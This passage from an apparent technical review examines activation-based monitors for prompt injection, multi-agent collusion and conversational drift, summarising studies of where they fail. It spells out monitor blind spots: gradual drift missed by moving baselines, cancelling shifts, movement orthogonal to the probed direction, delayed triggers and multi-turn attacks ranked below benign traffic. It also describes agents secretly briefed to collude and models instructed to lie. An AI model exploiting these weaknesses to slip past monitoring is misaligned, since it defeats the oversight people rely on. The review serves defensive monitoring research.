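For such short answers, a monitor that already runs the model with and without a document could compare the two answers, which is even simpler. Oldfield and colleagues made their labels this way, so here the comparison would measure the change directly. It would work less well if the question made no sense without the document, or if the harmful action came many steps later.

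### Three pitfalls from collusion probes

Good baselines don't make up for badly chosen examples. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) studied probes meant to detect AI agents that secretly work together. In their main task, three to eight copies of Qwen3 14B discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. Some receive a private instruction, the brief, to steer the group towards an option that the evidence doesn't support. Published probes had seemed to detect these agents almost perfectly, but much of that success came from three features of the tests.

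The first was that the outcome was already visible. Earlier tests scored the discussion after the vote, when a rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.990. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing, and language models acting as judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67. A delta monitor therefore has to take its later reading before the action it is supposed to predict. TaskTracker does this, because it reads the state before any reply. A delta between averages over whole replies partly measures what the model has already written.

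The probes also detected the brief more than the decision to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same brief and refused. A probe trained in the published way couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers as negative examples separated them perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the brief and private messages from the context and rescored the same replies. The removal also gave the probe unfamiliar inputs, which may explain part of the drop.

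Subtraction doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. If the earlier state comes before an instruction and the later state after it, the delta preserves the signal that an instruction is present. One detector in the study compares each agent's state with an average of 100 normal messages and flags agents that differ. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents without a brief. The equivalent test for a delta would include, as negatives, documents whose instructions the model ignores or refuses.

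Training a probe on agents' decisions helped somewhat. The researchers gave agents the same brief, let each choose whether to join, and trained the probe to separate joiners from refusers. With the brief removed, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other probe. As a monitor for whole discussions, its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding more examples of joiners didn't improve the detection rate.

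The last pitfall is comparing a probe with a text monitor that sees less information. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so the public discussion contained little for a monitor to detect. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 86% for the strongest probe. Much of that gap comes from the probe's indirect access to the private brief. When Mohsin and Rahman gave a word-count classifier the private prompts, it caught 49%.

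A monitor for injected instructions can usually access the document, so an activation-based monitor should be compared with a text classifier that receives the same document and the user's task. Outperforming a classifier that reads only the model's reply would be much weaker evidence that activations help. The case for using activations is stronger when the monitor can't access the relevant text, or when the same words affect the model differently in different contexts.

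## Which changes leave no difference, or a misleading one?

Subtracting one projection from another is valid only if the direction represents the same thing at both readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that what a direction represents can change within a few turns.

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and with yes-or-no questions whose answers they knew. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. A logistic regression then learned to separate factual from false answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Its weights gave a factuality direction. They fitted an ethics direction in the same way, using questions about ethics. To track a direction over a conversation,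 they computed a margin,

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the regression's score, $a_i^+$ is the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. A negative margin means that wrong answers now lie farther along the "factual" direction than right ones.

A simple prompt reversed both directions, making the factuality and ethics margins negative. In the prompt, the user announced that it was opposite day, and two example questions followed with deliberately wrong answers. The directions may have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, rather than truth or ethics. The researchers therefore refitted the factuality direction on training data that included opposite-day examples, so that it would work with or without the prompt.

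The refitted direction still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model was conscious, and the other was a role play about chakras in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither of them, but repeating the first with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic and stayed roughly the same for general questions. Gemma's accuracy in answering the questions followed the same pattern:

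| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The researchers chose the layer partly by how well it classified general questions in these same conversations, which slightly favored finding that general facts stay stable. They also tested few conversations, some of them extreme, so it isn't clear how often such reversals happen. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the internal state adapts to the role the model is playing.

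### What a fixed direction leaves out

Let $u_0$ be the direction that separates true from false answers on some topic before a conversation, and $u_1$ the direction that does so afterwards. The change of interest is then

$$h_1 \cdot u_1 - h_0 \cdot u_0 = (h_1 - h_0)\cdot u_0 + h_1 \cdot (u_1 - u_0)$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the earlier and later states. A monitor with a fixed direction computes only the first term on the right.

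Suppose true answers about chakras project to +2 and false ones to −2 before the conversation, and the conversation reverses this. If the model gives the true answer first and the false one later, it scores +2 both times, so the difference is 0 although the missing term is −4. If it gives the true answer both times, its score falls from +2 to −2, which looks like a switch to the false answer. A smaller rotation causes a smaller error. If the direction turns by 60 degrees, the monitor registers only half of any movement along the new direction.

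Steering can fail for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer. Adding it normally made Gemma more likely to say yes, but after the chakras conversation it made Gemma less likely to. After the consciousness conversation it had close to its normal effect, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

Refitting the direction during the conversation is difficult because general facts kept their old direction while the topic's facts reversed, so no single new direction fits both. Checking the monitor with general questions would not have revealed the reversal. The monitor would need questions about the current topic with known answers, and would have to process both answers to each question at every reading. This takes a lot of computation, and somebody has to know the topic in advance.

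It takes less work to fit one direction on examples from throughout many conversations. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn and found that each was most similar to those of the neighbouring turns. This suggests a gradual shift, so the study pooled all the turns. Pooling gives a reasonable average direction, but it wouldn't have caught a reversal limited to one topic.

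Documents can also turn a direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared four models' states before true and false completions of the same statement, with and without a paragraph of context. Adding the context turned the true-minus-false difference by nearly 90 degrees in the early layers and by the least in the middle layers, though the angle never reached zero. The angle was larger when the paragraph contradicted what the model already knew than when it agreed. Part of the angle is probably noise, since each difference comes from a single statement. In the two smaller models, irrelevant text often turned the direction more than relevant text did, so the size of the turn isn't a reliable sign of influence.

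A difference can also reverse for a reason unrelated to the trait. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gave models pairs of facts, such as that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava. It then subtracted the state for a question about one person from the state for a question about the other. The difference kept its direction when the names changed but reversed when the facts swapped order. Anyone who made a contrast direction from such pairs without varying the order could measure which fact came first instead of the trait.

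### An earlier state that is already compromised

Even with a stable direction, a difference shows only what has changed since the earlier reading. Suppose an agent's projection is normally near 0 and a poisoned email has moved it to 5. If the monitor takes its earlier reading after the email and the next document moves the projection to 5.2, the difference is only 0.2. If a harmless document instead brings the projection back to 0.5, the difference is −4.5, and a monitor that flags large changes, whether positive or negative, would flag the recovery.

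Some conversations start from an abnormal state. Lu and colleagues also tracked the main direction along which roles vary, and some therapy and philosophy conversations were already low on it at the start. Some writing conversations also started low, but then moved back towards the assistant role. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found a similar pattern in what chatbots wrote to simulated users with mental health problems. In one group of conversations, concerning behaviour appeared after the first turn and stayed at a high level. If the reference reading had been taken at the second or third turn, that behaviour would have counted as normal.

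The remedy is to take the reference from data known to be clean. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026), a statistical paper on monitoring decisions, estimates its reference once, from a period assumed to contain no change, and then freezes it. This also keeps scores from different times on the same scale. A single conversation may contain no such period, so the reference would have to come from other conversations. But normal projections vary with the subject and the user, so a reference from outside the conversation brings back the variation that subtracting the conversation's own earlier state was meant to remove. If creative writing normally projects to 4, an alarm level of 4.5 would catch the poisoned email but also flag a good deal of fiction.

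### Drift that is too slow for a moving reference

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which studies drift in e-commerce data, distinguishes a moving reference, taken from the recent past, from a fixed one, taken before any drift. A moving reference can miss gradual changes. If a projection rises by 0.3 per turn for 12 turns and the alarm level is 1, a monitor that compares each turn with the previous one never raises an alarm, although the total rise is 3.6. A monitor that compares each turn with the starting point raises an alarm at the fourth turn, when the rise reaches 1.2. The mental health audit found concerning behaviour that built up gradually across turns.

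More elaborate moving references can have the same weakness. *Priors in Time* (2025) splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. This is a sensible way to account for context, but a monitor that keeps only the new part could discard much of a steady drift, because such drift is fairly predictable from earlier tokens.

A fixed reference has a different drawback. If a harmless change of subject moves the projection by 2, every later difference includes that 2 until the subject changes back, and CUSUM would soon raise a false alarm.

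Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several turns. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and two co-authors, 2026) tests how a detector designed for single prompts performs on such conversations. The detector, GradSafe, uses gradients rather than activations. It computes how the model's weights would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely reply, then compares this gradient with the average for known unsafe prompts. The researchers applied it to stretches of one or more user turns and took the highest score in each conversation.

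One study used 537 multi-turn attacks written by people. The AUC with three-turn stretches was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were 183 synthetic ones about subjects like cooking and travel, but 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The synthetic conversations were easier to tell from the attacks because they were mostly two turns long. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak text, which made them harder to distinguish, but the researchers kept them because real traffic includes such conversations.

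More context didn't help on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUCs against real conversations, with a second set of 149 successful attacks that an automated system had generated:

| Text scored together | Llama, human attacks | Llama, automated attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| Three turns | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven turns | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
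| All turns | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

Sheta and Masoudi attribute the decline on Llama to dilution, in which each harmless turn adds material that pulls the gradient away from the unsafe reference. The smaller TaskTracker distances for long injections may have a similar cause. But dilution can't explain the result on Qwen, where scoring all the turns worked best. The automated attacks are more worrying, because with three or more turns the detector usually ranked them below harmless conversations.

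The study also tested subtracting a baseline for the surrounding context, which made detection worse. The three-turn AUC fell from 0.761 to 0.667, or to 0.717 in a version that used projections. The researchers conclude that subtraction removed some of the unsafe signal along with the harmless context. That is plausible when an attack is spread over several turns, because the context then contains part of the attack. This is a rare direct test of subtracting context, though the result may not carry over to activations.

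*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that by the end of successful gradual attacks, the model's activations for its harmful replies were closer to those for benign text than to those for harmful text. Comparing the activations with a fixed reference would help only if they had moved away from it in a direction the monitor measures. None of these attacks was designed to fool a monitor, but adversaries have evaded activation monitors by optimising against them.

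### Movement at a right angle to the direction

Projecting a delta onto a direction can leave out the part that matters. For example, a delta of (0, 5) projected onto the direction (1, 0) scores 0.

Real trait directions can be close to this extreme. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measured cosines between three directions at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

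| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis and refusal | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Assistant Axis and a compliant persona | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Refusal and a compliant persona | −0.180 | −0.279 |

In Llama, moving the internal state by 10 towards the compliant persona raises its projection on the Assistant Axis by only 1, and moving it by 10 away from refusal raises the projection by about 1.2. Both changes could make the model more willing to help with something harmful, but a monitor on this axis would show it moving slightly closer to its default character. The monitor could also raise false alarms about harmless roles, because an angel is about as far from the assistant on this axis as a demon.

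Monitoring several directions reduces the gap, but each one needs its own examples and adds false alarms. Ten independent directions that each flag 1% of harmless documents would together flag 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each direction could flag only about 0.1%. If the scores follow a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations, so the monitor misses more small changes along any one direction.

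Braun and colleagues found that directions for the same trait can be far apart when the prompt format differs. Changing the wording can also change the direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) made directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, using identical tasks wrapped in 36 combinations of evaluation and deployment wording, for ten models. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.3749 (an angle of about 68 degrees) for directions from different wordings.

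Averaging directions over many wordings should help to a limited extent. If every pair had a cosine of 0.375, the average of six directions would have a cosine of about 0.54 with the direction from a seventh wording. Even an unlimited number of wordings would raise this only to 0.61, the square root of 0.375. More tasks with the same wording would hardly help, since the direction from a single task already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set.

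### Shifts that cancel

Comparing two endpoints also misses movements that reverse in between. If a projection goes from 0 to 3 and back to 0, the difference between the first and last readings is 0, even if the model did something harmful while the projection was at 3.

Lampinen and colleagues observed such reversals when they replayed a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The factuality margin swung with the side the model was taking. A monitor that read the state only after the sceptic's turns might have found almost no change. In the chakras conversation, the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. That exchange undid part of the shift, so comparing the first and last states would have understated how far the model had moved.

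*Model vs. User* (2026) shows how two summaries of the same conversations can disagree. The study steered the values that models expressed and tracked them over several turns. In one condition, the assistant's instructions favoured one value and the simulated user favoured the opposite. Averaged over the conversation, the assistant's side prevailed in all three models. But the net change from the first turn to the last was −1.96 for Qwen and −0.73 for Llama 70B, because the models expressed the value strongly at first and then much less, a pattern that neither number shows alone.

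Reading the state at every turn can catch brief changes, but each reading is another chance for a false alarm. *Deciding When to Decide* divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of readings. If scores follow a bell curve and the total permitted rate is 5%, this raises the threshold from 1.6 standard deviations for one reading to 2.8 for 20. A brief shift of two standard deviations would then usually go undetected.

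Averaging the readings over a window reduces the number of tests but lets shifts cancel inside the window. Suppose the reference average is 2, the window covers two turns and the scores alternate between 0 and 4. Every window then averages 2, the same as the reference. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) analyzes such cases for data streams in general and finds undetectable changes for sliding, growing and fixed reference windows. A fixed reference can therefore miss some changes even with unlimited data. Using windows of different lengths would expose the alternating scores in this example but would require more tests.

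### Effects that come later

Suppose a document tells an agent to change the bank details on the next invoice. Just after the agent reads the document, the projection of its internal state on a relevant direction might rise by 0.2 and stay there for several turns. When the user mentions an invoice, the projection might rise by 4. A monitor that takes readings only around documents would miss the second change, because a user message triggered it.

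A model can also form its decision while it reasons. In *Why2Speak*, models had to decide whether to intervene in a conversation between several people, and the decision was much easier to read after they had reasoned. Before reasoning, probes had a modest advantage over the text, but only on full conversations, not on short reconstructed scenes. In the automated attacks, the unsafe content typically appears even later, only in the model's reply, which Sheta and Masoudi's detector never reads.

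A monitor can take further readings during the reasoning and just before each consequential action. If it still compares them with the state from before the document, the difference will include the document's delayed effect and the effects of everything else the model has read or written since. This makes it harder to tell which document was responsible, and an alarm just before an action leaves little time for review. The detector also has to work on the kind of text present at each point. In *Why2Speak*, a probe trained on the short scenes performed near chance on full conversations.

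Testing likely triggers in advance would give more warning. For example, the monitor could add a question about an invoice after each document and compare the model's states with and without the document. This works only for triggers that somebody has thought of, and each trigger adds computation for every document.

### The wrong layer or the wrong token

The model's state may change in a part that the monitor doesn't read. If a document moves the projection by 0.1 at layer 8, 3 at layer 16 and 0.2 at layer 24, a monitor on layer 24 will probably miss the change.

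The best layer depends on the model and the trait. Lampinen and colleagues could read factuality reliably only from about layers 24 to 26 of Gemma 3 27B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a prominent early direction classified plain statements correctly but labeled true negations as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, a more general truth direction had replaced it. An early-layer monitor could therefore register the word "not" as a change from true to false. Truth also became readable at different depths depending on whether a task required recalling a fact or reasoning in several steps.

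A monitor can also detect different things about the same behaviour depending on which layer it reads. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements truthfully, deceptively or with no instruction about honesty. In Llama 3.1 8B, the deceptive instruction changed the internal features most sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the truthful and neutral conditions stayed close together. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, fitted separate factuality directions for honest and lying runs of the same model. The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, began to diverge around layer 9, became perpendicular in the middle layers and were nearly opposite in the late layers. A monitor on the middle layers could detect the instruction to lie, but a direction fitted on honest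 runs would give almost no reading of truth in those layers when applied to lying runs, and a reversed reading in the late layers.

The choice of token also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) read the state at the last token to detect whether a prompt looked like a test. This worked in the middle or late layers of five models, but in Nemotron3 49B the probe was near chance in all but the first few layers. The study therefore also averaged that model's probe scores over all the prompt's tokens. Averaging can recover a signal that is spread over the prompt, but it weakens a concentrated one. For example, a change of 10 at one token becomes 0.1 when averaged over 100 tokens.

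Reading many layers together is a more promising remedy. Yang and colleagues projected the states at every layer onto three directions and trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Failed attempts looked like successful lies along one direction, because the model had been told to lie in both cases, but like honest answers along another. Combining the directions therefore helped separate the instruction from the model's response to it.

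The drawback is that the classifier has more to learn and can depend on its training examples in more ways. Its accuracy fell to 77% on instructions with new wording. When the researchers trained it on explicit instructions to lie and tested it on role plays that only gave the model a reason to lie, such as a salesperson's commission, its accuracy was 68%.

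## How noisy are the scores, and do thresholds carry over to new data?

AUC measures how well scores rank documents within one test set, but a monitor in use applies a threshold chosen in advance to documents from any source. If clean documents from a new source all score higher than the clean documents used to set the threshold, the monitor will flag many of them, even if it still ranks poisoned documents above clean ones.

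TaskTracker's false-alarm rate can change greatly on new data. If its distances follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary clean documents on Mixtral would flag about 70% of the untampered chat logs that Abdelnabi and colleagues had the model summarise. The same threshold would flag about 1% of those logs if the user's task included the most emphatic warning.

### Topic and format

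The most thorough test of transfer to new sources used only the later state. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, injected instructions and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones included everyday instructions and emails from the energy company Enron. The main probe was a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer activation at the end of the user's message.

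In ordinary cross-validation, one splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every test prompt then has relatives from the same dataset in the training data. Fomin compared this with leaving out a whole dataset, training on the others and testing on the one left out. (Two similar password datasets counted as one, which made 17 rounds.) The AUCs were:

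| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9. For Llama, the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

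Results for single datasets varied much more. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. On the smallest Qwen model, the equivalent probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The false-positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 17.4% on the Enron emails. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset.

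Probes could do well in cross-validation by detecting which dataset a prompt came from, because six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from raw activations with 89.1% accuracy at the last layer and 86.4% at an earlier one, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. Datasets with only one label don't explain the whole gap, though, because it was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

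The held-out AUC also combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. Some of the drop may come from differences in the probes' scales, which would affect thresholds more than ranking within a dataset. But ranking within datasets also got worse, as shown by AUCs ranging from 0.655 to 0.994 within individual mixed datasets.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies:

- Training the probe to ignore anything that reveals the source raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.4 points.
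- Four ways of reweighting the training data changed it by between −1.0 and 0 points.
- Deleting 22 sparse-autoencoder features that seemed specific to particular datasets, on Gemma, raised it by 0.7 points.
- Removing the 16 directions that best identified the source lowered it by 1.75 points.

Removing the source directions improved detection by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and reduced it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. This result is the most informative because removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin concludes that the directions for source and for malice partly overlap, so removing one also damages the other. The study did not tune these remedies exhaustively, so a better version might work.

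### Would deltas transfer better?

None of these probes subtracted an earlier state, so the result may not apply to deltas. Subtraction should help when datasets differ in something that comes before the first reading. For example, all the password attacks shared one system prompt, which a probe on the later state could learn to detect. A reading taken between the system prompt and the attack would contain much of the same information, so subtracting it would make the prompt harder to detect.

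Subtracting the earlier state from the later one can't remove differences between the documents themselves. An Enron email and an encyclopaedia paragraph both arrive between the two readings, so the delta includes everything that distinguishes them. If each training dataset has only one label, a delta probe could learn to recognise the dataset instead of the property being labelled, just as a later-state probe could.

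TaskTracker's paired training examples largely removed this shortcut, and they would do the same for a later-state probe. Fomin describes TaskTracker as trained and tested within the same datasets. That is a little unfair, because its clean test documents came from a collection that was not in the training data, but the training and test documents were both encyclopaedia-style text.

The closest thing to a held-out dataset for deltas is the private collection on which TaskTracker's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.934. This 6.2-point drop is close to the 8.4-point drop for Fomin's Llama probe, though the models and data were different. It seems reasonable to expect deltas to transfer better than probes like Fomin's across user tasks and system prompts, and about as badly across kinds of document. Nobody appears to have tested this by holding out whole datasets.

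### Length

Long documents may be a bigger problem for TaskTracker. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, tested its public code with Llama-3 8B on four collections of short texts and two of long documents:

| Collection | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection (short) | 5% | 91% |
| MMLU (short) | 3% | 91% |
| BoolQ (short) | 0% | 54% |
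| Dolly (short) | 0% | 31% |
| NarrativeQA (long) | 71% | 66% |
| Musique (long) | 86% | 78% |

On Dolly and BoolQ, a lower threshold might have caught more attacks without many more false positives. Zou and colleagues varied the threshold on the four short collections and found none that gave good false-positive and false-negative rates on all of them.

The results on long documents are more worrying because TaskTracker flagged clean ones more often than poisoned ones. If length had only raised all the scores, poisoned documents would still have triggered more alarms. At this threshold, an alarm on a long document was not useful evidence that it was poisoned.

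Zou and colleagues developed PIShield, a competing detector, so they had an interest in this comparison. PIShield is a linear probe on the later state after the document alone, and they report that it averages 0.5% false positives and 1.4% missed attacks. Its training data included texts of up to 10,000 words, while TaskTracker was trained mainly on single paragraphs, so the comparison is weak evidence about subtraction. Each long collection also had only 100 clean and 100 poisoned documents. When a text was too long for a detector, Zou and colleagues divided it and counted an alarm on any piece as an alarm on the whole text. This inflates false positives, but dividing a document in two would only raise a rate of 5% to about 10%.

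TaskTracker's private test also included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, and its AUC was much better than these results would suggest. But the test used a different model, and Abdelnabi and colleagues don't give a separate result for the long documents.

Length seems to cause similar trouble for Attention Tracker, a detector that measures how much of the last token's attention goes to the user's instruction instead of the accompanying data. It averages this share over attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention step) chosen because their attention to the instruction drops during an attack. Its developers claimed that heads chosen once on synthetic examples would work on other datasets. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested this claim on five models. The average AUC was 0.97 on short, single-turn prompts but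 0.57 on AgentDojo, where simulated agents encounter injections in tool results.

Kawasaki and Lee wanted to test whether thresholds carry over, but they report only AUCs, which measure ranking rather than how well a fixed threshold works. The AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.83 across models, on a sample of only 51 cases. Where the AUC is near 0.5, this omission hardly matters, because no threshold will work well. They suspect that even harmless tool results, when long and structured, draw attention away from the user's instruction.

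Training on AgentDojo raised Attention Tracker's AUC only to 0.62. A classifier that weighted every attention head reached 0.94, partly because it could use heads whose attention shifted towards the user's instruction during an attack, which Attention Tracker discards. When trained on another dataset, the classifier had an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. The attention therefore contained a usable signal, but training on other data didn't help the classifier much in detecting it.

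Kawasaki and Lee also trained ordinary probes on the later state. These averaged 0.58 across datasets, far below the 0.912 of Fomin's Llama probe. They trained each probe on a single dataset, sometimes with very few examples, while Fomin trained on all but one of a large collection of datasets. This suggests that more varied training data helps a good deal, though it doesn't remove the problem.

A more elaborate classifier can also make transfer worse. Classifiers trained on AgentDojo with one Qwen model had an average AUC of 0.835 on the three other datasets when they adjusted for the variance of each head separately, but 0.621 when they also adjusted for correlations between heads. This kind of correction improves a mean-difference detector on familiar data, but it evidently depends on correlations that change from one dataset to another.

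### Position and layer

Moving the reading by a few tokens can change detection rates. Fomin compared readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the final formatting token before the reply, four tokens later. At the last layer, using the later token lowered detection of one set of email injections from 71% to 29% and raised detection of HarmBench requests from 43% to 65%. The model had already processed the whole prompt at both positions.

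The choice of layer mattered even more for BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. The probe classified 63% of the examples correctly at the last layer, 14% at layer 25 and 7% at layer 19. About 95% of the examples are attacks, so the probes at the earlier layers must have missed nearly all the attacks. These figures use a fixed threshold, and accuracy might be higher with a different one, but a threshold chosen for one layer or token can't be reused for another.

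The position of the injection within a document matters much less to TaskTracker, though its distances were somewhat larger for injections at the end.

### Sampling, model versions and rounding

The model's random choice of words adds noise only to readings taken after it has begun to reply, because the same opening can then lead to different replies and internal states. One could measure this noise by replaying a conversation many times with the same user messages and recording how much the delta varies, but no published study of deltas seems to have done so.

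There is also little evidence on model updates. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on one version of a model works on a fine-tuned version. An update can change the average score of harmless documents without changing how well the probe ranks documents, so the operator would need to check the threshold again even if the AUC stayed the same.

The TaskTracker experiments ran two models at full precision and four at half precision, but never ran the same model at both, so they don't show how much numerical precision affects the scores. Rounding errors matter more after subtraction because they are larger relative to a small difference than to the original numbers. In the standard half-precision format, numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.0625 apart. If a coordinate moved from 100 to 100.1, the later value would round to 100.125 and the computed change would be 0.125,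 which is 25% too large. Errors in thousands of coordinates should mostly cancel in a projection, but a coordinate with very large values and a large weight could still distort the score.

The closest measurement of this noise comes from a monitor that reads text. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B judge the actions of AI agents, always choosing its most probable next token. The same input should in principle always give the same verdict, but when they repeated 500 calls, only 97% of the verdicts matched. Small rounding differences between runs probably caused the other 3%. A single activation should be more stable, because a verdict follows a chain of generated words and an early difference can change the words after it.

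### When attacks are rare

Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one document in 1,000 is poisoned, and a monitor catches 95% of poisoned documents and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 documents, it catches 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are real.

This share is called precision. If $\pi$ is the proportion of documents that are poisoned,

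$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.095%. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in testing, it would take roughly 3,150 harmless documents to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

A stricter threshold usually misses more attacks too. With Fomin's Llama probe, reducing the false-positive rate from 3.0% to 0.4% lowered the detection rate for injections in documents from 60.4% to 20.5%. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from about 2% to about 5%.

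This problem is hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then tested several detectors at lower attack rates. These detectors read records of the agents' tool calls, so only the arithmetic about attack rates carries over to activation monitors.

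One detector, a logistic regression on which tools an agent used and how it behaved, had an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each real attack it caught. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would fall to 0.4%.

Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those designed to be hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A false-positive rate for TaskTracker would also depend on the harmless text used to measure it. A rate measured on encyclopaedia paragraphs would be far below the rate for a service that summarises chat logs.

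The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, probes caught too few cases to work as the only monitor when false alarms directly affect users. A higher rate is acceptable if an alarm only triggers further analysis.

### Calibrating on local harmless traffic

The simplest fix is to collect harmless documents from the place where the monitor will run, score them, and set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of their scores. This requires no examples of attacks and gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, as long as later harmless documents resemble the ones collected.

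Adjusting the threshold for a new setting works best when the setting raises all the scores equally. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless documents and 3 for poisoned ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless documents and catches 75% of poisoned ones. If both averages rise by 2 in a new setting, the old threshold flags 37% of harmless documents. Raising the threshold to 4.33 restores the original performance.

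If only the harmless average rises, the same new threshold brings false positives back to 1% but catches just 9% of poisoned documents. The harmless and poisoned scores now overlap much more, and moving the threshold can't separate them. The operator would not discover this from harmless traffic, because the false-positive rate is 1% in both cases. Measuring the detection rate requires examples of attacks in local documents.

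When Abbasi and colleagues tested the logistic regression on kinds of work and tools it had not trained on, it flagged 50% to 72% of harmless sessions. They then used 200 unlabelled sessions from the new setting to reset the threshold so that the overall alarm rate matched the original. This reduced false positives to between 22% and 31%. But a recurrent network reset in the same way caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, compared with 68% in the original setting. Detectors trained on one benchmark also ranked sessions from another no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52, so no threshold could have made them useful there.

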